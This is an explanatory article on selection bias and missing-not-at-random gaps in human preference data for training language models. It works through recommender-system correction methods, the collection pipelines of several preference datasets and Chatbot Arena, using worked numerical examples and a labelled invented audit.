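# Selection bias in human preference data for training language models

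## How preference data is made, and what missing-not-at-random means

Selection bias is the error that occurs when the cases someone has observed differ systematically from the cases they want to learn about. When language models are trained, it affects human preference data, which records which of two answers a person liked better. Developers use this data to make a model more helpful, more polite or safer, assuming that the recorded choices represent what people would choose in general. But people judge only a tiny fraction of what a model could write, and neither the answers they see nor the people who judge them are chosen at random. Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, had the same problem earlier because their users rate only some of the available items. Statisticians have terms for such gaps in data and several methods for filling them. Whether those methods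 also work for language models depends largely on how the preference judgments are produced.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Researchers describe a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt (the user's question or instruction). Developers first train it to predict text and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that imitation is not enough because written answers are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct version to copy. Comparing two answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), therefore uses comparisons.

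To create a preference pair, a developer takes a prompt, samples two responses from a model or a mixture of models (the sampling policy) and asks a person to choose between them. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the public dataset PRISM, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair records which of these two responses the person preferred, but not how the same person would have judged a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa" or a full page on South African politics.

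In practice, annotators often mark their choice on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales, with a tie in the middle, and eight-point scales, which don't allow ties. Developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. Some judgments come from paid workers recruited by a data vendor, and others from ordinary users who are shown two answers at once in a chat application. A typical vendor contract might run for six weeks, and Lambert's example of a smaller one costs around $500,000. Buyers want pairs sampled from the model they are training or from closely related models (on-policy data), which already narrows the range of text that anyone judges. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other.

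Outsiders can rarely examine any of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many open projects use no human judges. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly released model, developers combined pairs labelled by an AI judge with pairs constructed so that one response was stronger than the other.

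People do not always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants rejudged the same pairs of responses after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and responses that differ in their use of memory may be harder to rank than most, but the result illustrates why researchers treat choices as probabilistic.

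The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

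A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. To build one, developers usually take a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices likely. For a pair in which a person chose A over B, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores A two points above B, and 2.13 if it scores A two points below B. Training lowers the average loss over all collected pairs. The trained reward model can then score any text, but its scores for kinds of text that nobody has compared are extrapolations.

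In the last stage developers train the policy to produce responses with high scores. Let π be the policy in training and π₀ a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it stood after the imitation stage. The aim is to make

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

as large as possible, where the reward is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit faults in the reward model instead of improving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

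π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher, that response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. These ratios are the same even if the one-point difference is a reward model error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives the score as β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that all responses to the prompt share. The shared term cancels in any comparison, so the log-ratios can take the place of the scores:

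loss = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] ).

Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. DPO is simpler to run, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and averages over collected pairs. Neither its loss nor the reward model's includes a term for comparisons that nobody made.

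### Ratings that nobody gave

Recommender systems pose the problem in a simpler setting. The two fields already overlap where developers train reward models on user behaviour, such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies selection bias as one of two main difficulties in doing this. In a film recommender, the ratings form a table with a row for each user, a column for each film and a true rating in every cell, most of them hidden. A rating becomes visible only if the user came across the film and then decided to rate it.

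Suppose 100 people watch a film. Twenty are fans who would rate it 5, and the other 80 would rate it 2, so the true mean is (20 × 5 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 2.6. If each fan submits a rating with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05, the system receives on average ten 5s and four 2s, and the naive mean of those 14 ratings is 4.14. A larger audience would not correct this error, because with a million viewers in the same proportions, the naive mean would be even more likely to fall close to 4.14.

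Real users behave somewhat like this. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with listeners of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. In 2006, the researchers asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with ones the same people had earlier chosen to give. Among 5,400 participants with at least ten earlier ratings, ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer for the random songs. When asked, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

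However, the survey answers suggest that people tend to rate songs they feel strongly about, whether they like them or not. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love and 78% songs they hate, compared with 37% for songs that leave them neutral. Much of the surplus of high ratings probably arose before listeners rated anything, because they could steer the station's playlist towards music they liked.

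Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing, which *Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) defines. Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to any of the values. If each of the 100 viewers rated the film with probability 0.14, the system would again receive 14 ratings on average, but 2.8 of them would be 5s and 11.2 would be 2s, with a plain mean of 2.6.

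Data are missing at random (MAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends only on information the analyst has. Despite the name, the gaps can be very uneven. Suppose the service knows which viewers are fans, for example because they follow the film's director, and everyone within a group is equally likely to rate. Fans still supply most of the ratings, but the ten fans who rated represent the ten who did not, and the four non-fans who rated represent the other 76. The analyst can average the ratings within each group and weight each average by the group's share of all viewers, which gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6.

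Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, or on an unrecorded cause of it, even after accounting for everything that was recorded. In the film example, most of the missing ratings are missing because they would have been 2s, so the data are MNAR if nobody recorded who is a fan.

It is impossible to tell from the observed ratings alone which mechanism produced them. An audience of 71 fans and 29 others who all rate with probability 0.14 would also typically produce ten 5s and four 2s, and for that audience a mean of about 4.1 would be correct. Dumelle and colleagues call assumptions about the mechanism hard, if not impossible, to evaluate directly. Marlin and colleagues did not treat the difference between their two sets of ratings as conclusive, and based their case on both that difference and the survey answers. They could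 not have measured the difference without the ratings of random songs.

### Weighting the ratings that did arrive

The probability that a given rating becomes visible is its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed rating in proportion to one over that number. A fan who rates the film stands for 1 / 0.5 = 2 fans, and one of the others who rates it stands for 1 / 0.05 = 20 people:

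(10 × 5 / 0.5 + 4 × 2 / 0.05) / 100 = (100 + 160) / 100 = 2.6.

The correction works because, over many repetitions, the propensity in the denominator cancels the probability that the rating turns up at all.

Survey statisticians had long used such weights when Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied them to tables of ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments*. The paper compares showing a user a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases one wants to know the outcome of treatments that most people never received. In one test, they took a table whose true ratings they knew, revealed about 5% of it, and used that part to estimate the mean errors of two artificial predictors. The true errors were 0.102 and 0.026. The naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked the worse predictor first, while the weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026. On the Yahoo data,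 tested on ratings of randomly chosen songs, weighting cut the mean squared error of a standard prediction method from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, the gain was modest, from 1.20 to 1.09.

All this requires propensities. A company that decides by lottery what to show can simply record them. When users choose for themselves, the propensities have to be estimated, and Schnabel and colleagues offered two ways to do it. The first, logistic regression, predicts from recorded features whether a rating will appear, and it succeeds only if those features account for the choice. The second uses a small random sample. Suppose a random poll finds that 20% of viewers would give the film a 5 and 80% a 2. Of the 100 viewers, ten submitted a 5 and four submitted a 2, so the propensity of a 5 is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, and the propensity of a 2 is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. This method works even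 in an MNAR case where nobody recorded who was a fan. A single film wouldn't need these propensities, since the poll already gives its mean rating, but one poll can supply propensities for a whole catalogue if people's rating habits are the same across it.

Errors in the propensities cause errors in the estimate. An analyst who believes that the 80 others rate with probability 0.1 will count each of their ratings for ten people instead of 20 and estimate 1.8. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods guess propensities from an item's popularity, which tends to understate how often users come across obscure items. In *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025) found that the usual formula also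 pushes popular items down too far.

Weighting also requires overlap, which means that everything one wants to learn about must have had some chance of being judged. If none of the 80 others ever rated films they disliked, no weight could recover their 2s, and the formula would return 1.0, calculated from the fans' ratings alone.

Small propensities are nearly as bad as zero. With a propensity of 0.05, four of the others rate the film on average, and each one moves the estimate by 0.4. It would not be unusual for only two to rate it, which gives an estimate of 1.8, or for six to, which gives 3.4. Across repetitions the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the propensity is 0.005 instead, then about two times in three none of the others rates the film, and the estimate is around 1.0. When one does, that person counts for 200 people and the estimate rises to 5.0. The average over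 endless repetitions is still 2.6, but the estimate from any one dataset is likely to be far from that.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of viewers makes the estimate vary less between samples but adds a small bias. The samples with two and six of the others (at the original 0.05) then give 3.0 and 2.4. Schnabel and colleagues also concluded from their error bound that deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities may help.

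### Starting from a prediction

A doubly robust estimate begins with a prediction for everyone and uses the weights only to correct it. For N viewers,

estimate = average prediction + (1 / N) × sum over observed ratings of (rating − prediction) / propensity.

Take a poor prediction, 3 for every viewer. Each fan's rating exceeds it by 2 and each of the others' ratings falls short by 1, so the estimate is

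3 + (10 × 2 / 0.5 − 4 × 1 / 0.05) / 100 = 3 + (40 − 80) / 100 = 2.6.

The correct propensities compensate for the wrong guess. If a model instead predicts 5 for fans and 2 for the others, there are no errors to weight, and the estimate is 2.6 whatever the propensities. Even the crude guess of 3 reduces the estimate's standard deviation from about 0.8 to 0.4, because the errors are smaller than the ratings.

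These are the results for the expected ten 5s and four 2s when the analyst works with right and wrong propensities:

| Estimate | Correct propensities, 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.1 instead of 0.05 for the others | 0.14 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mean | 4.14 | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.14 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 3 for everyone | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.14 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 5 for fans and 2 for the others | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

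In theory, a doubly robust estimate needs only the prediction model or the propensities to be correct, but this result concerns large samples. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated studies of 500 subjects in which a treatment had a true effect of 1. With good overlap and roughly balanced groups, the doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 0.11, about the same as the 0.10 for a plain prediction model. With poor overlap, its error rose to 0.47, against 0.14 for the prediction model, even though both ingredients were correctly specified. When overlap was poor and the prediction model was wrong, adding correct propensities raised the error from 1.09 to 2.11. Extreme weights multiply the prediction model's mistakes in the regions where it has the least data.

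Yang and colleagues recommend checking overlap first and, where it is poor, restricting the question to subjects with adequate overlap. In their simulation, dropping subjects with extreme propensities reduced the error from 2.11 to 0.19. But the simulated treatment had the same effect on everybody, so leaving people out did not change the right answer. In the film example, leaving people out would change it, because an analyst who discarded all viewers with a propensity below 0.1 would be left with the fans and a mean of 5.

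The table column with 0.14 for everyone illustrates hidden confounding, a weakness that Li (2026), in *PUID*, stresses in recommender systems. Something unrecorded, such as a user's salary, affects both whether people interact with an item and what they think of it. Fourteen of 100 viewers rated the film, so 0.14 is an accurate propensity for an analyst with no record of who is a fan, but weighting by it still returns the naive 4.14, as does the doubly robust estimate that starts from 3. Randomised data can reveal the distortion, but they are costly to collect. Without them, the analyst has to assume some limit on how strong the hidden cause can be. Li estimates such a limit separately for each user and item, assuming that hidden causes matter little wherever recorded features already predict exposure well. The observed ratings cannot confirm that assumption either.

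## Writing down which responses could have been judged

In the film example the target was the mean rating of 100 known viewers, each of whom had an opinion whether or not they submitted it. A preference dataset comes with no such list. Before anyone can say which judgments are missing, the developer has to decide whose preferences count, on which prompts, and over which responses. Since people differ, let r(u, x, y) be the score that person u would give response y to prompt x. A natural target is then the

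average of r(u, x, y) over people u, the prompts x they would send, and the responses y that the trained policy would write.

The responses are the awkward part, because the trained policy does not exist yet when people make their judgments.

Which annotators to choose depends partly on what their judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases (extension), supply evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is harmful (evidence), or have a say in their own right as members of the public (authority). Removing an annotator who often gives unexpected answers makes sense under extension, but under authority it changes whose preferences the model will learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that some annotations express no real preference,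 in which case no correction for missing data can recover one.

### Six places to lose a judgment

A judgment reaches the training file only if a person takes part, that person encounters the prompt, the system samples the two responses and shows them together, the person votes, and the vote survives filtering. The probability that all this happens, called the judgment's propensity, is the product of the probabilities of these six steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The developer can't calculate this product without knowing all six.

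Preference datasets often record little about who took part. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not link choices to annotators, according to an overview in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). That paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, links choices to 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. Entry rules like these show who could not take part, but not how likely an eligible person was to join. Open voting sites have no entry rules, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered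 Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they may favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised nations.

For prompts, too, some selection probabilities are known and others are not. Wang and colleagues drew prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat, after sorting them by language or by topic and complexity. A developer can record the chance of drawing a given prompt from such a pool, but nobody knows the chance that a given conversation entered the pool. Community Alignment includes both assigned prompts and prompts that annotators wrote themselves. When annotators write their own, the same unrecorded trait can shape both the question and the judgment. As a result, datasets differ greatly in subject matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined prompts in which users make claims and found that factual matters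 dominated HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment had more about morals, relationships and how people see themselves.

The developer has the most control over which responses exist. For HelpSteer3-Preference, 17 models wrote the answers, and each pair came from two different models. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists three batches in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF: answers from base models, answers selected by a preference model, and answers collected during online training. In the later batches, the answers annotators saw depended on what earlier annotators had preferred. The model version and the selection rule therefore belong in the record along with the text.

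Not every sampled response is judged. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation, so these had zero probability of being judged. Software may also decide which model answers. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends harder questions to a larger model. A plain average over the router's log could rank the larger model lower only because it received harder questions.

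Paid annotators normally judge whatever they receive, and HelpSteer3-Preference required three to five annotators per pair. Users of a chat application can ignore a request for feedback, and the log seldom records why they did.

Filtering comes last, and it often depends on the judgments themselves. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings run from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The developers removed any pair for which at least one annotator considered neither response valid. They then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. Suppose five people give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The three closest ratings average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the pair is labeled as response 2 being better, although two of the five clearly preferred response 1. If only three people had judged the pair, giving 2, 1 and −2, the developers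 would have dropped it. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the release, but the developers did not train reward models on them.

Such filters can remove many annotations. The developers and vendor of an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), excluded about half of theirs. Some of the excluded annotations are careless, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, as diverging, and a strict filter would treat much of that disagreement as noise.

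A filter may also use a model's output. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut 40 million pairs to 26 million, keeping pairs that no person had verified only if their labels agreed with reward models or AI judges. This tends to discard choices that contradict the current reward model, including those that could have corrected it. In an earlier stage, however, they had looked for pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong. Their best model beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, so such curation can improve accuracy even though it selects pairs by their labels.

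### Conditions for learning from the remaining choices

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to give conditions under which the surviving choices show what people would choose in general. Causal inference is the study of what would have happened under a different action. They treat a prompt and its two responses as a treatment given to a person, and the person's choice as the outcome.

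- **Consistency** means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make if assigned that prompt and that pair. It fails if something unrecorded about the presentation, such as which answer appeared on the left, changes the choice.
- **Unconfoundedness** means that who judges which texts is unrelated to how they would judge them. Expertise can violate it, because experts may both receive different texts and prefer different answers.
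- **Positivity** means that every prompt, with every pair of responses, has some chance of being judged. If the analyst works within groups of users, this must hold in each group, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* reserves the word overlap for that version.

Together these conditions guarantee that

share who would choose A over B if everyone saw the pair = share who chose A among those who saw it.

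Positivity is close to meaningless for whole texts. A language model assigns nearly every string some probability, but a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of 0.5, has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰. Any dataset will therefore contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar therefore describe a weaker requirement. If preferences depend on texts only through a limited number of hidden features, such as completeness or tone (latent sufficiency), it is enough for every combination of those features to have some chance of being judged (latent positivity). A reward model can then learn about an answer nobody has seen from other answers with the same features.

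Even this can fail. Their example is an answer that is both complete and succinct. Complete answers tend to be long and succinct ones tend to leave things out, so few responses are both. Suppose completeness adds a points to the score, succinctness adds b points, and every pair sets a complete, long answer against an incomplete, short one. If people choose the complete answer 73% of the time, then a − b = 1. Both a = 1, b = 0 and a = 3, b = 2 fit this perfectly, but they predict different choices between a complete long answer and a complete succinct one. With b = 0 people would be indifferent, while with b = 2, 88% would choose the succinct one. More pairs of the same kind would not show which values are right. In the experiments of Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, too, reward models were less accurate when latent positivity was limited.

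The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this example, a few incomplete long answers would be enough, because comparing them with incomplete short ones reveals b. Nobody would need to see a complete short answer. But this works only if the reward is the sum of the points, so the developer has replaced an assumption about the data with one about the shape of the reward.

Zhang and colleagues found a shortage of this kind in ordinary chatbot use. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 language models on two broad dimensions of values from international surveys. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. For survival values, which stress economic and physical security, the figure was 30%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice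 more random, did not reliably widen the range of values. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the figures to 60% and 53%, which shows that the models could express these values but seldom did so by default.

### Are unsampled responses missing not at random?

Frauen and colleagues warn that confounding can be especially troublesome when responses or annotations are missing not at random. This is a natural worry for missing votes, but responses that the model happened not to write usually don't fit that description.

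The possible judgments form a table with a cell for every person, prompt and pair of responses. The texts identify the cell, so they are known even where the judgment is missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) defines data as missing at random if, given the variables recorded in every case, whether a value is missing is independent of the incomplete variables and of all unrecorded causes. A sampler that uses only the prompt and recorded information meets this condition, because its choices cannot depend on a judgment that nobody has made. A good model writes more of the answers people like, so its responses will score better than an average over all possible text. The condition still holds, because that connection runs through the wording of the responses, which is recorded.

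Marlin and colleagues explain why this matters for training. Under MAR, the probability of everything the developer observes splits into two factors:

P(pattern of gaps | recorded information) × P(observed judgments | reward model).

The reward model's parameters appear only in the second factor. The parameters that make the observed judgments most likely therefore also maximize the whole product, so training can ignore why some judgments are missing.

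In online collection, first-round judgments can influence which responses the model writes in the second round. The gaps then depend on a variable that is itself incomplete, so the data fail Mohan and Pearl's condition. They can still satisfy the statistician Donald Rubin's original 1976 definition, which requires only that the gaps depend on values someone observed. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) documents how often later authors cited Rubin for a stronger condition than his. The factorisation above needs only Rubin's version, as long as the first-round judgments stay in the analysis. If a developer discards them, the factorisation may no longer hold, for instance because the same people judged both rounds.

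Even under MAR, the reward model can be wrong. Suppose people's score for an answer of L hundred words is L − L²/8, which rises up to 400 words and then falls. The sampling policy writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and people judge each possible pairing equally often. A reward model that can only fit a straight line will add about half a point per hundred words, and its predictions for these pairs will be within three percentage points of the truth. But it will also predict that 95% of people prefer an 800-word answer to a 200-word one, when only 18% do.

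The error in this example comes from misspecification, because the true curve is not a straight line, and from extrapolation beyond 300 words, not from data that are MNAR. Reweighting the pairs could improve the fit at chosen lengths up to 300 words, but it cannot add judgments at 800. A reward model with a squared term would recover the whole curve, but only because its assumed shape happened to be correct. Mohan and Pearl treat positivity as a separate requirement because, without some observed cases for every combination of variables, the missing values can be anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the same limit for Bradley-Terry models and DPO, which identify differences in reward only within the range of the comparisons people made.

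The strict MNAR case arises when unrecorded satisfaction or personal traits affect which judgments are recorded. Suppose 1,000 users see the same pair of answers and split evenly. The 500 who prefer the short answer are mostly in a hurry, and only 10% of them vote. Of the 500 who prefer the long answer, 30% vote. The developer receives 50 votes for the short answer and 150 for the long one, so a Bradley-Terry model puts the long answer 1.1 points ahead when the true difference is zero. Perfect records of how the model sampled the two answers would not reveal this error. Voluntary signals such as copying have the same weakness. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats a copy as something that happens only when a user is satisfied and also chooses to act.

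Recording the cause helps only if the analysis uses it. If the log records who was in a hurry but the developer trains one reward model on all votes without that information, the model still gives 75% for the long answer. Similarly, Marlin and colleagues note that for ratings, MAR can hold for a full model of the data and fail for a simpler one.

When the cause is not recorded, Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis and partial identification, which give a range instead of a single number. If the developer assumes that neither side votes more than three times as readily as the other, the observed 75% is compatible with a true share between 50% and 90%. This interval is wide, but it includes the true share and makes the assumption explicit.

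### What differs from recommendation

Recommender systems have a finite catalogue, so Marlin and colleagues could test listeners on randomly drawn songs. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes another dataset, in which 290 users each rated 16 items drawn at random from 300. *KuaiRec* (2022) provides a fully observed table of users and items, in which researchers can hide entries and check their estimates against the true values. Text has no counterpart to these datasets, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and a uniform draw from them would be gibberish. Any "random" sample of responses is random only with respect to some model, so a test on it covers what that model tends to write.

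Exposure is easier to determine for language models than for recommender systems. A recommender's log often does not show whether a user noticed an item. Liang, Charlin and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, treat exposure as a hidden variable and infer it from behaviour. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) models it as a mixture of a user's lasting habits and the system's reaction to past ratings, and notes that estimating self-selection well would require completely random recommendations. A language model, by contrast, computes the probability of each token it generates, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the response.

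That product is the right number only if the system shows whatever it samples. Suppose it writes four responses and shows the one that a reward model scores highest. A response at the top of the reward model's ranking becomes four times as likely to appear as its token probabilities imply. One at the median becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and one at the tenth percentile becomes 250 times less likely (4 × 0.1³ = 0.004). The developer can correct for this if the log includes the selection rule and the scores, but still has to estimate the probabilities that people take part and vote, much as in recommendation.

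Preference datasets also differ from recommender data in having fewer judgments per item. Hundreds of people may rate one song, which allows a recommender to estimate an average and a propensity for that song. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* notes that often at most one user judges a given pair of responses, and that the propensities are often unknown. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. With one judgment, nobody can tell an unusual answer from an unusual annotator, so the reward model can learn about a response only from its resemblance to other responses. Community Alignment is an exception, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

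Finally, a recommender chooses from films that already exist and stay the same when the recommender changes. Recommenders do have feedback loops, since past ratings affect what users see next, but these loops only change which films get attention. When developers train a policy on a reward model, the policy starts writing responses that were rare or absent when people voted. Training also pushes it towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. In the example with answer lengths, training would favour 800-word answers that nobody had judged. An audit of old data therefore has to state which policy it is for.

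### An audit of an invented dataset

Suppose a company runs a gardening chatbot with 200,000 monthly users. It wants to know how all of them would choose among answers from its next model, version 4, to the questions they ask. In one month, it collects 300,000 prompts but ends up with only 4,000 usable choices. The largest loss is 243,000 prompts dropped at random, which introduces no bias. The 15,000 pairs of answers that users saw but did not vote on are a greater concern, because nobody knows why those users abstained.

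| Stage | What happened | On record | Probability known? | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 24,000 of 200,000 users opted in | Country, language and age of account, but not gardening experience | No, only an estimate from recorded traits | MNAR if experience affects both opting in and taste |
| Asking | These users sent 300,000 prompts, and a privacy filter deleted 30,000 | Text of the remaining 270,000 | No for the questions; yes for the filter, which always deletes personal details | No overlap for prompts with personal details |
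| Sampling | A lottery chose 27,000 prompts; version 3 wrote both answers for 80% of them and version 2 for the rest | Texts, model version, temperature and token probabilities | Yes | MAR, but version 4 may write answers unlike any of these |
| Showing | The app withheld 7,000 nearly identical pairs and showed 20,000 in random order | All pairs, including those withheld, and screen positions | Yes, 0 or 1 by a fixed rule | MAR, but no overlap for nearly identical pairs |
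| Voting | Users voted on 5,000 pairs | Choice and time taken, but no reason for not voting | No | MNAR if haste or satisfaction affects both voting and choice |
| Filtering | The company dropped 800 ties and 200 votes cast within three seconds | All 5,000 votes in the internal log, 4,000 in the released file | Yes, from the rule and the internal log | Reversible with the log; MNAR for anyone who has only the released file |

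## Choosing people and prompts on volunteer comparison sites

A public comparison site collects data only from people who choose to visit, and it has no list of users to sample from. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone can put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. Its main product is a ranking of models, but developers also use its prompts and votes for training, so who visits and what they ask affects the preference data.

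### From a visit to a vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site collects votes. A visitor writes their own prompt, since the site suggests none. The software draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, continue the conversation before deciding, or leave. The names appear after the vote. The platform has since become a company called Arena, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. Visitors can vote as often as they like.

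The platform controls how the two models are drawn. Visitors decide whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote, and nobody knows how likely each of those decisions is.

By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. Google Analytics counted more than a million visitors by March, but some of them used a chat mode that has no voting, so it is unclear how many people saw two answers and left without voting. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. This cannot be checked against the public log of votes, which includes a scrambled network address and the language of the prompt but not the voter's age or occupation.

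More is known about the prompts. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. A wide range of topics can still be lopsided. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note that a released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The site also rejected prompts of more than 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents. The mix changed over time too, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in the month the site introduced a Chinese ranking and later fell to 6.2%.

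The mix of questions can change how far ahead a model appears to be. When Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. At those rates, GPT-4 would win 75% of the votes if visitors split evenly between the two topics, and 58% if a tenth asked about games and the rest about films.

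Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students to re-judge a random sample of comparisons after checking the facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%, which is good evidence that most visitors vote sensibly. But the students saw only questions that visitors had chosen to ask, so their agreement doesn't show whether those questions, or the people who asked them, are typical.

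### What weighting by pair can correct

The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model instead of one per response. The site does not draw all pairs equally often, because a vote on two closely matched models is more informative than one on a mismatch. In the method of Chiang and colleagues, the chance of drawing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about it:

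s / √n − s / √(n + 1),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and s measures how much those votes vary. In a simulation based on past votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates as precisely as 6,800 votes on randomly drawn pairs.

To undo the uneven draw, they weight every vote by one over the probability of drawing its pair. The scores are those that minimise

sum over votes of [1 / P(pair)] × (Bradley-Terry loss for that vote).

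This is the inverse propensity weighting from the film example, and here the platform knows the propensities because its own software sets them. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, receive 1,000 votes:

| Pair | Result | Chance of being drawn | Votes | Weight per vote | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 60% | 0.8 | 800 | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| A and C | A wins 50% | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
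| B and C | B wins 80% | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Without weights, the fitted scores put A 0.31 points ahead of B, mainly because of the 800 direct contests between them. With weights, B is 0.14 points ahead, because it does much better than A against C. The weighted fit describes how each model does against an even mix of opponents, which is the target Chiang and colleagues chose. If one score per model described the votes exactly, the two fits would differ only by chance. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that votes on the site don't fit that description, so the weights affect the result.

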